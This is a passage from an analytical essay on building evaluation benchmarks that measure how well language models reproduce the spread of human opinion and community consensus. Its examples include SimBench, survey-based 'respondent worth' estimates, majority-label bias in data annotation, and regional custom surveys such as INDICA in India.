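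All 35 models in the common-sense study were instruction-tuned, and the researchers took their silicon samples from the models' individual answers. They mention asking for percentages instead, but didn't do so. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.13 is therefore a fair result for its silicon samples, but it probably understates how well the model could estimate people's disagreements.

Newer models' answers also vary too little. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting people's personality scores, survey answers and choices in economic games. The leading general-purpose models' answers had only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of people's answers. For Centaur-70B, which was trained on psychology experiments, the figure was 93%. Centaur-70B ranked second at matching distributions but eighteenth at predicting individuals. Claude Opus 5 ranked third at matching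 distributions and first at predicting individuals.

Predicting individual answers accurately can conflict with matching the spread of opinion. If a model knows little about a person, its best guess is the most common answer in that person's group. Repeating this guess for everyone in the group maximises the number of correct predictions but removes all disagreement within it. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that the most accurate model it tested, with 57.9% accuracy, preserved only half the spread of people's answers. On one question, a tuned model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, even though the average among Kenyans was 3.44 on a ten-point scale.

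### SimBench

The most extensive benchmark of this kind is SimBench. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of people's answers, ranging from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles. They told each model which group had answered a question and asked it to predict the percentages. The original formula was

score = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) ÷ TVD(people, equal shares))

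A perfect prediction scores 100, and one that is no closer than giving every option an equal share scores 0. If 95% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, an equal split is 0.45 away from the human answers. A model that predicts 68% yes is 0.27 away, which is 40% less than 0.45, so it scores 40.

The formula becomes unstable when people are closely divided. Against a 55 to 45 split, equal shares are off by only 0.05, and a model that always answers yes scores −800. For an exactly even split, the formula divides by zero. The final version of *SimBench* (2026) therefore divides by the average distance of equal shares across the dataset. If a dataset contained only the 55 to 45 and 95 to 5 questions, that average would be 0.25. A model that always answered yes would score −80 on the first and 80 on the second, so it would average 0 even though it matched the majority on both.

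Of the 45 models that Hu and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with 40.80 out of 100. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than predicting equal shares would. The top score means that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was about 40% lower than the error from predicting equal shares, not that it answered 40% of the questions correctly.

It scored 67.2 on American opinion surveys but only 5.5 on risky gambles. On ratings of jokes it scored −19.2, which means that predicting an equal share for every answer would have been more accurate. Giving models more time to reason made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning may be a poor match for the quick judgements people make.

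Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but it helped less as disagreement increased and lowered scores on the most divided questions. They measured disagreement by entropy, scaled from 0 when everyone gives the same answer to 1 when all answers are equally common. Tuning stopped helping at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of about 76 to 24.

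The correlation is −0.94, but it was calculated from averages of many questions grouped by entropy, so individual questions must vary more. The researchers used the method that suited each kind of model, measuring base models by their answer probabilities and asking tuned models to state percentages. Because the methods differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. A further analysis attributed a gain of 6.46 points to tuning itself, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points to their narrower range of answers.

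SimBench's top score comes from a model released in February 2025. In November 2026, *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) still cited 40.80 as the best result. However, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including much newer ones, on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, six of which also supplied data for SimBench. They expressed the results as a number of people:

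worth = *V* ÷ *G*

where *V* is the average variance of a single person's answer and *G* is the model's average squared error. A model is worth 23 respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a survey of 23 randomly chosen people. On a yes-or-no question with a 60 to 40 split, such a survey would typically be about 10 percentage points off.

Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents and GPT-6 Astra 21, while giving every answer an equal share was worth 4. Claude Fable 5.2's typical error was therefore a little less than half that of equal shares. This suggests progress since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it can't be converted into a SimBench score, because squared error penalises large mistakes more heavily and the seven survey programmes don't include SimBench's gambles and jokes, on which models did poorly.

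Some of these figures may be inflated because the models had seen the survey results in training. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents, which suggests that it remembered published answers. Bang and colleagues therefore added 250 poll questions from October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended. The models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents on these. The higher values are partly due to most of the polls coming from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better.

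A model can be accurate on average and still make serious mistakes on some questions. The worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Checking against a second model is a poor way to find these questions, because when the best model was more than five points off, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Combining all sixteen models' predictions made them only slightly more informative, equivalent to asking 25 respondents instead of 23. Benchmark designers still need to survey people to learn how divided they are.

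### The views that a majority label removes

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling published between 2020 and 2025 at seven research venues. They argue that majority voting discards the views of minority groups, especially on subjective questions such as whether a comment is hateful, and that the resulting labels often reflect a Western, white and male perspective. Common measures of label quality make this worse because they reward agreement, so a designer can improve the scores by removing raters who disagree.

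Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up 20% of the raters. Within that group, 80% find the comment hateful, but only 30% of the other raters do. In total, 40% call it hateful, so the majority label is "not hateful". A model that agreed with most of the insulted group would be marked wrong.

Munir and colleagues also criticise the assumption that raters are "noisy sensors" whose disagreements are errors for a statistical model to correct. This criticism applies to methods such as Dawid–Skene when no single correct label exists. It applies less to cultural consensus theory, which tests whether a group shares one set of answers before giving some members more weight.

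The review is better evidence that this problem exists than of how common it is. Its conclusions come from grouping papers by theme, and its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which would favour papers already concerned with whose views count. One study it cites found that changing the mix of raters altered 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic, which is enough to matter to the people affected.

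Keeping the percentages solves only part of the problem. In the example of the insulting comment, the distribution would preserve the view of the 40% of raters who found it hateful. But it would be identical to the distribution for a comment that 40% of every group found hateful. To show that the people the comment insulted strongly objected, the benchmark would need a separate distribution for them.

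Munir and colleagues also recommend having raters explain their answers and discuss disagreements. In work on hate speech in conflict zones, raters disagreed on as many as 71% of cases, and discussion among local experts brought out context that a single label could not record. Discussion can also clear up misunderstandings that would otherwise look like differences of opinion. But raters who have talked to one another no longer answer independently, so benchmark designers should also keep the answers raters gave beforehand.

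### When a single answer is better

Some decisions require one answer. A website has to either remove a comment or keep it, and an assistant that helps someone choose a gift for a host has to recommend something. If a distribution shows that 40% of people would remove the comment, someone still has to decide whether that is enough, and following the majority isn't always the right way to decide.

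A model that matches the spread of opinion can also agree with people less often than one that always gives the majority answer. Suppose 80% of people say yes. A model that always says yes agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. A model that says yes at random 80% of the time matches the spread exactly, but agrees with that person only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Anyone who wants a single reply that most people would accept should prefer the model that always says yes.

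Careless answers also distort majority labels less than they distort distributions. If 95% of a population would say yes but a fifth of the raters click at random, the survey will show about 86%. The majority label is still correct, but the distribution is off by 9 percentage points, so a model that predicted the true 95% would lose points.

On factual questions, a model that matches the spread of human opinion also reproduces people's errors. In McCoy's simplified example, 67% of people believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. A model whose answers matched this distribution would give the wrong capital to about two users in three. Using the majority answer as the label would be no improvement, since it would reward a model for giving the wrong capital every time.

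Asking the model to predict the percentages avoids both problems, because the model can still give the right capital as its own answer. For opinions and customs, the same method lets a model give one useful answer without implying that everyone agrees.

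## Changing the population

A consensus label holds only for the group whose votes produced it. Nguyen and colleagues write that their metric can "be flexibly adapted to any other population of interest", and the formulas work for any group because they use only yes-or-no answers. But the common-sense study surveyed only one group, English speakers on Mechanical Turk, nearly all of them in the United States. Of the 2,046 participants, 80.5% were White, 50% were Democrats and 26% were Republicans. Their average age was 44, and about 62% had at least a four-year college degree. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how GPT-4o, which ranked below two thirds of these participants, would rank among American college students.

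Their data include too few ratings per statement to answer such questions for most subgroups. The 532 Republicans judged 50 statements each, so each statement got about six Republican ratings. If 60% of Republicans reject a statement, six randomly chosen Republicans would still label it "agree" about 46% of the time, partly because the study counts a tie as agreement. Changing the population therefore usually requires a new survey.

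### Adapting the survey

The adaptation has six steps:

1. Define the group.
2. Recruit a sample of its members.
3. Translate the items, or rewrite those that make no sense to the group.
4. Tell the raters whom "most people" refers to.
5. Work out the majority's answer to each item.
6. Score the model against the new labels.

Membership in a community is often a matter of degree. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, surveyed more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They judged who belonged to each community by nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and sense of identity. Someone who grew up in Seoul and has lived in Osaka for twenty years would meet some of these criteria for Japan and fail others, so a survey that selected people by residence alone would cover a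 different group.

One study recruited more than 150 people per community, with a spread of ages and genders, and sought people from different regions in China and different ethnic groups in Singapore. Random subsets of a community's sample were closer to the full sample's values than samples from the other countries were. A small survey of Koreans is therefore a better guide to Korean values than a larger survey of Japanese people.

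Demographic groups within the same culture also differed, by an average of 0.306 on a questionnaire about basic values, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Some of the difference within cultures is probably due to chance, because the subgroups were small. Even so, a sample of only young people, or of people from only one region, could be nearly as misleading as a sample from another country.

Many of the original statements are about American politics, so translation alone won't make every item usable. A translator could put "Lizzie fletcher will be a effective leader" into Malayalam, but few people in Kerala would have an opinion about an American congresswoman. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, ran into a similar problem with Samiksha, their evaluation of health chatbots in India. Data workers translated 260 questions from a chatbot's records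 into three Indian languages, but non-specialists struggled with questions such as which vaccines go with "Penta". Many questions also relied on earlier messages or mentioned local government schemes. The researchers left all of them out of the evaluation and plan to let workers rewrite such questions more freely.

Rewriting the items makes scores harder to compare, because each group then has its own test. A designer could keep a common core of items, such as "A ball is round", and report scores on these separately from scores on the local items.

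The original survey didn't define "most other people". In a survey of Kerala, one rater might think of their neighbours and another of the whole of India. A rater who correctly predicted the Indian majority could then lose a point if Kerala's majority disagreed. The question should name the group, and the model should get the same wording. If the items haven't changed, the model's own opinions can be reused, but the model has to make new predictions.

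The last two steps are simple arithmetic, and the same arithmetic limits how much a model's consensus score can change. If two groups' labels differ on 10% of the items, the score can change by at most 10 percentage points, because the other labels are the same. Whether it rises or falls depends on which group's labels the model matches more often on the disputed items.

### Pooled samples and weights

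Suppose a survey covers 800 people from one group and 200 from another. If 70% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group agree with a statement, that makes 560 + 40 = 600 people in favour. The pooled label is "agree" with a 60% majority, although 80% of the smaller group rejected the statement. Surveying a million people in the same proportions would give the same result.

Weighting can correct a sample that has the wrong proportions. If the survey had reached 950 people from the larger group and only 50 from the smaller one, 67.5% would have agreed. Counting each member of the smaller group as four people and each member of the larger group as about 0.84 restores the correct 60%. The smaller group's own label is still "disagree", and no weighting of the pooled sample can express both labels.

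To reverse the pooled label, the smaller group would need more than 40% of the total weight, twice its share of the population. A designer might have good reason to give it that much weight, for example if the statement concerns that group more than anyone else. But this is a decision about whose opinion should matter, and the designer shouldn't present it as a correction for sampling error.

Weighting also can't supply the answers of people who weren't asked. Only about 8% of the participants in the common-sense study were Black, an average of fewer than two Black raters per statement. About 15% of the statements would be expected to have no Black raters, and so no answers from them to weight. Similarly, weighting English speakers' answers can't show what people who speak no English think.

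In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed an earlier way to make the choice of voters explicit. They trained a model on toxicity ratings of online comments to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. A designer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for instance how many women or Black people should sit on it. The program then draws suitable raters at random and averages their predicted ratings. It does this for 100 juries and takes the median result.

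The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. Non-White people's share of jury seats was 2.9 times their share of the dataset's original raters. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. Munir and colleagues cite this figure, rounded to 14%, as the effect of changing the mix of raters. But the standard classifier also made its predictions in a different way and was less accurate, so some of the verdicts might have changed even with the original mix.

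A bottom-up benchmark shouldn't use predicted jurors, because its labels have to come from real people. It could still use the counterfactual jury, another idea from the same research, which is the smallest change in membership that would reverse a verdict. In the pooling example, a proportional jury of 12 would have two members from the smaller group, and the average verdict changes to "disagree" once that group has five. Publishing this number would show readers how much a label depends on the choice of voters.

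### Five regions of India

National samples can hide the same kind of split. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) introduces INDICA, which tests whether everyday customs are the same across India. It covers eight areas of life, including food, festivals, money and traffic, chosen from a standard anthropological classification. GPT-4 helped write the questions, and the researchers reviewed them all.

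Five people from each of five regions of India (North, South, East, West and Central) answered all 611 questions in their own words. They were recruited on Prolific and had lived in their region for most of their lives. A question got a label for a region if at least four of the region's five participants gave equivalent answers. GPT-4o sorted the answers first, and two people checked every decision. This left 515 questions with a label in at least one region, and 1,630 regional labels in total.

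| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift for new parents | Jewellery | Bangles | Clothes | Clothes | Jewellery and sweets |
| Auspicious fabric for celebrations | Silk | Silk and cotton | No consensus | Silk | Silk |
| Time of year with the most discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Are tinted car windows allowed? | No | No | No | No | No |

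Of the 132 questions that had a label in all five regions, 52 (39.4%) had the same answer in every region. The regions agreed most often about traffic and least often about festivals. In South India, for example, the harvest festival game was Jallikattu, in which people try to hold on to a bull, while in Central India it was kite flying.

The 39.4% depends partly on how strictly the researchers compared answers, and a looser rule would have produced more agreement. They counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different customs. Bangles are jewellery, so the North and South may disagree less about gifts for new parents than the table suggests.

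Twenty-five people are also very few to represent India. South India alone includes several states with different main languages, yet the same five people supplied all its answers, so an unusual group could have affected every label for the region. The small samples explain many of the missing labels. If 80% of people in every region shared a custom, it would get a label in all five regions only about 22% of the time.

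Chance is a poorer explanation for the 80 questions on which the regions had different labels. If 80% of people in every region gave the same answer, four out of five respondents in a region would agree on a different one less than 1% of the time. A custom that split the whole country 60 to 40 could produce contradictory labels more easily, but it would get a label in all five regions less than 2% of the time. INDICA is therefore decent evidence that some Indian customs vary by region, but 39.4% is not a reliable estimate of the share that don't.

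The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3. In one test, each question named a region, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" Gemini 3 Flash graded the replies. Between 13.4% and 20.9% of replies were fully correct, depending on the model. With half a point for partly correct replies, scores ranged from 49.5% to 52.6%.

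The models were completely wrong only 10.6% to 17.8% of the time, and most replies were partly correct. Of 100 partly correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the researchers examined, 89 included too much, one included too little and ten did both. When asked which colours people avoid in West India, models gave the expected answer, black on auspicious holidays, but added details about mourning and particular weekdays. Some of these details might be true, since the label contains only what four or five people wrote. The low percentages of fully correct replies therefore partly measure how closely the models matched the length of the labels.

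The other test used 79 multiple-choice questions on which at least three regions had different answers. The questions didn't name a region, so a model's choices showed which customs it treated as typically Indian. All eight models chose Central India's answers 1.25 to 1.46 times as often as expected by chance, and North India's 1.14 to 1.32 times as often. Most models chose answers from the East and West less often than expected.

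Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from the large amount of Hindi text online and from Bollywood's influence, but didn't test this. A preference for broad answers could also contribute, since a model that chooses "jewellery" over "bangles" because it covers more cases would appear to favour the North. Each model answered every question 30 times, which makes its preferences on these 79 questions clear but doesn't show whether they would hold for other questions.

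### What people do and what others expect

The wording of a survey can matter as much as the choice of group. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, studied situations in which a custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one example from their collection, a dinner guest in India is expected to wait for the host but would rather start while the food is hot. They asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 such situations and what would be socially appropriate.

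In Brazil and India, people put the preference first more often when saying what they would do than when judging what was appropriate. The difference was small in the United Kingdom. It was reversed in the United States and South Africa, where people said they would follow the custom more often than they judged it appropriate to do so. The gaps were modest, and each country had only about 40 participants on average. But the results suggest that "What would you do?" and "What is appropriate?" can produce different labels, and that the direction of the difference can vary by country.

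Yao and colleagues also asked people about their own values and their community's, and got similar but not identical answers. They point out that beliefs about a community can repeat stereotypes or lag behind changes in what its members think. In nearly all the cultures they studied, language models playing local people gave answers closer to the values people attributed to their community than to people's own values. A designer who used these simulations to check a survey of personal opinions could wrongly conclude that the survey was at fault.

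Borah and colleagues found that people agreed with one another least about situations in their own country. This may be because they know how often their compatriots bend the rules, while outsiders may know only the rules. A survey of outsiders could therefore produce a larger majority among people who know less, so high agreement doesn't prove that the raters know the country.

The language models often chose the same answer as most people, but were much worse at reflecting which situations divided people. The best correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was only 0.24. Telling the models to answer as a person from a particular country, with a given age and gender, made some models answer more like the participants and others less so.

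### Communities that build their own tests

Members of a group can also help design the benchmark instead of only answering its questions. Twelve Wikipedia volunteers did this with Wikibench, a system for labelling edits to articles, and labelled 757 edits (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Each volunteer could record whether they thought an edit was damaging and whether its author had meant well. The volunteers then discussed disagreements and settled on a shared label, while the system kept their individual answers. They also refined the definitions of the labels and decided which edits to include.

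The resulting answer key reversed a ranking of two AI tools for detecting damaging edits. Wikipedia's developers had tested the tools on past edits, labeling an edit as damaging if other users had reverted it, and the newer tool had done better. With the volunteers' labels, the older tool had an 84% chance of rating a random damaging edit as riskier than a random harmless one, compared with 79% for the newer tool. People revert edits for many reasons. In one case, a vandal had repeatedly reverted an edit that repaired the vandal's own damage, and the newer tool flagged the repair.

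This is a good argument for asking a community what it considers damaging instead of inferring it from past behaviour. But the older tool had also learned from Wikipedia volunteers' labels, which may have given it an advantage. Only 57% of the edits had labels from at least two people, so many of the "community" labels each reflected just one person's judgment. Twelve active volunteers may also judge edits differently from Wikipedia's occasional contributors.

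Samiksha gave the community control over the questions but had no answer key. Hamna and colleagues interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask and what makes a good reply. Fifteen data workers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question was whether eating papaya leaves helps against dengue. The researchers decided against reference answers because writing them would have taken medical experts too much time and many questions had no single correct answer.

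23 native speakers rated replies from three models for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose the better of two replies. They preferred Qwen3 overall, while GPT-4o, which the researchers also used as a judge, preferred Sarvam-M, an Indian model. For individual replies, the AI judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.13 with people's ratings, but at about 0.40 with each other's. An AI judge would therefore have been a poor substitute for the local raters.

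The raters found accuracy hard to judge, and the researchers recommend having experts assess accuracy and safety separately. The 15 people who wrote the questions were aged 19 to 36 and used chatbots regularly, and 14 of them had studied beyond high school. Their questions may not represent those of older or less educated patients. The instructions included an example about snakebites, which led to several questions about rat bites. *UPDESH* (2025) later repeated the process on a larger scale, with 4,399 questions about health, education, finance and law in 11 Indian languages.

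### Disputes over whose consensus counts

Someone has to decide to treat South India as one group, and the people who live there may have no say. Madhusudan and colleagues used five regions because earlier Indian studies, including a review of blood groups, had done so. They acknowledge that customs may also vary by religion, caste and gender, and between cities and villages. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) argues that a benchmark can't claim to measure bias in India if it leaves out caste. INDICA had a different purpose, but families of different castes in the same region may follow different customs, and five participants are too few to show this.

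One reply is that the intended use should determine the group. If a chatbot will advise pregnant women in Karnataka, they are the relevant group, and a national sample would be too broad. This gives people a way to challenge the choice of group, though it doesn't make the choice neutral. Gordon and colleagues suggest publishing a jury's composition and letting anyone try others. They compare this to a rule in American courts that lets people object when a lawyer removes jurors for improper reasons.

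A developer could also choose the group that makes a model look best. Suppose a model agrees with the majority on 75% of items in each of 20 groups, and sampling error gives the measured scores a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 79% on average. A developer who reported only that score would overstate the model's agreement by about four points because of sampling error alone. The gain would be even larger if some groups really did share more of the model's opinions than others.

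Designers can prevent the first kind of selection by naming the population before they test any models and by reporting every group they survey. Nguyen and colleagues registered their instructions to the models in advance, and designers could also register their choice of population. Registration wouldn't stop a developer from picking a group already known to favour the model, so readers would still need to ask why that group was the right one for the model's intended use.

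Local agreement can also be wrong. In one Samiksha question, a woman has heard from a friend that wearing jeans all the time, especially at night, makes women less likely to have children. Even if most people in a district believed this, a health benchmark shouldn't reward a chatbot for confirming it. The label should come from evidence, as it should whenever a majority is wrong about a fact. Evidence sometimes supports local opinion over professionals. Another question describes older women who say that breastfeeding should begin immediately after birth, and hospital doctors who prevent it. The older women are closer to the World Health Organization's recommendation, which is to start within the first hour.

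Harmful customs are harder to handle, because evidence may not settle what people ought to do. Suppose most people in a town think a family should turn away guests of a lower caste. The correct answer to "Do most people here think so?" is "yes", and a model has to get this right to advise a visitor. But if the item is "Should the family turn them away?", the consensus label rewards a model for recommending discrimination.

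A designer can reject that label, but must then rely on their own moral judgement, which the survey was supposed to make unnecessary. Critics of bottom-up benchmarks could fairly call this inconsistent. I still think it is better to overrule a few labels openly, listing them and giving reasons, than to treat a vote as permission to harm the people who lost it. In many cases, the designer can avoid the problem by asking about the custom instead of endorsing it.

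National labels can also become stereotypes. Borah and colleagues warn that countries are a crude substitute for cultures, and Madhusudan and colleagues say their regional answers describe a sample, not whole populations. If the label for East India is "clothes", a model could score well by assuming that every new parent in Kolkata wants clothes. Reporting how many people gave each answer would help, as would dividing the country into smaller groups.

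Surveying smaller groups soon becomes expensive, though. Five regions, each divided into city and countryside and then into four religions, make 40 groups. With 23 raters in each, every item would need 920 ratings, compared with INDICA's 25. Smaller groups can also have their own stereotypes. A designer who can't afford the larger survey can still describe the label accurately, as the answer given by at least four out of five Prolific users from East India. The designer can also change the question to which gift is common there, so that the correct answer depends on the custom and not on whether a particular family follows it.
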